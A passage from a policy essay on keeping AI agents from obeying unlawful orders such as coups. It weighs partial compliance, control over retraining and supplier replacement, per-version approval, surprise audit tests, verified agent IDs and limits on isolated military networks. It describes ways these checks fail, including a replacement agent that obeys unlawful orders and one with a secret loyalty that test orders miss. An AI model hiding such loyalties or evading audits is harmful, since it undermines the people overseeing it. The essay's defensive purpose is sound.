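The agent might be able to carry out only part of the order. It could move Rennick's corps to a base outside Washington and wait there for confirmation, much as Colonel Cho told the troops behind him to wait short of the bridge. The corps would then be close enough to help if the emergency is real. But partial compliance does little to stop a plot made of small orders, where one agent books fuel, another closes a road, and neither has enough information to recognize a coup.

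### The override that no clause mentions

Even if a mandate allows no overrides, anyone who can retrain the agent, change its standing instructions or replace it with a different model effectively has one, because they can still get the result the agent refused to produce.

Developers deliberately keep the power to change their agents. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown through the company's legitimate processes, even when Claude disagrees, because nobody can yet verify that an AI's judgment is good enough to go without correction. An agent that resisted every change would be dangerous in other ways. The protection therefore has to come from rules about who may change the agent and how.

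The simplest way around the protection is to replace the supplier. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, OpenAI reached an agreement in principle within hours to take its place. A mandate needs to bind the buyer as well as developers, because a government could otherwise buy from any developer the mandate didn't cover. But replacing a working system normally takes longer than signing a form, and it requires engineers, purchasing officers and testers, some of whom might refuse to help or might disclose the plan. Procurement rules can preserve this obstacle by prohibiting officials who give the agent orders to follow from changing it, and by requiring someone outside the agency to approve each new version.

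The approval should cover one version of the agent, not the product in general. Hernandez Delgado suggests that material retraining or a jump in capability could trigger a new compliance review, as material changes to some regulated investment funds do. A regulator could also withdraw an agent's licence. The HALO Act similarly requires a new review of a weapon if its algorithms, missions or targets change materially. But people can disagree about what counts as material, and a small change can matter a lot if it makes the agent obey one particular person. It would be safer to record every change and let the outside evaluator decide which ones need a full test.

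Surprise tests could catch some unrecorded changes. If an auditor sent a disguised unlawful order every week, a replacement agent that obeys such orders 80% of the time would have only a 4% chance of passing two tests in a row. The auditor would still miss a change made on the morning of a coup, or an agent with a secret loyalty that the test orders didn't trigger.

According to Hernandez Delgado, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest verified IDs for compliant agents and rules that would make some unlawful AI actions legally void. With such IDs, other systems, such as an email provider or a weapon, could reject commands from an uncertified agent, including an untested replacement. Voiding an action could cancel a tax penalty or a dismissal, but it couldn't reverse a killing.

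Isolated military and intelligence networks are harder to supervise. The Alignment Forum proposal would give its review body a veto over removing the company's monitoring tools and only an advisory role in other decisions. But a company can't monitor a model on a network with no outside connection, and the customer may be able to alter the model there. The proposal would therefore allow only narrow models on such networks, for tasks like translation and maintenance, with licences that expire after 12 months. A government that wants capable agents on these networks would need auditors with security clearances and physical access, preferably from outside the agency.

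The executive can also change the rule the agent follows without changing the agent. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, within 90 days. Kelly's provision would write the 2023 policy into law, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Slotkin's bill refers to the version dated 25 January 2023, so later edits wouldn't loosen its requirements. The amendment filed with the House Rules Committee names the directive without a date, so the Pentagon could arguably change what the law requires by editing the directive.
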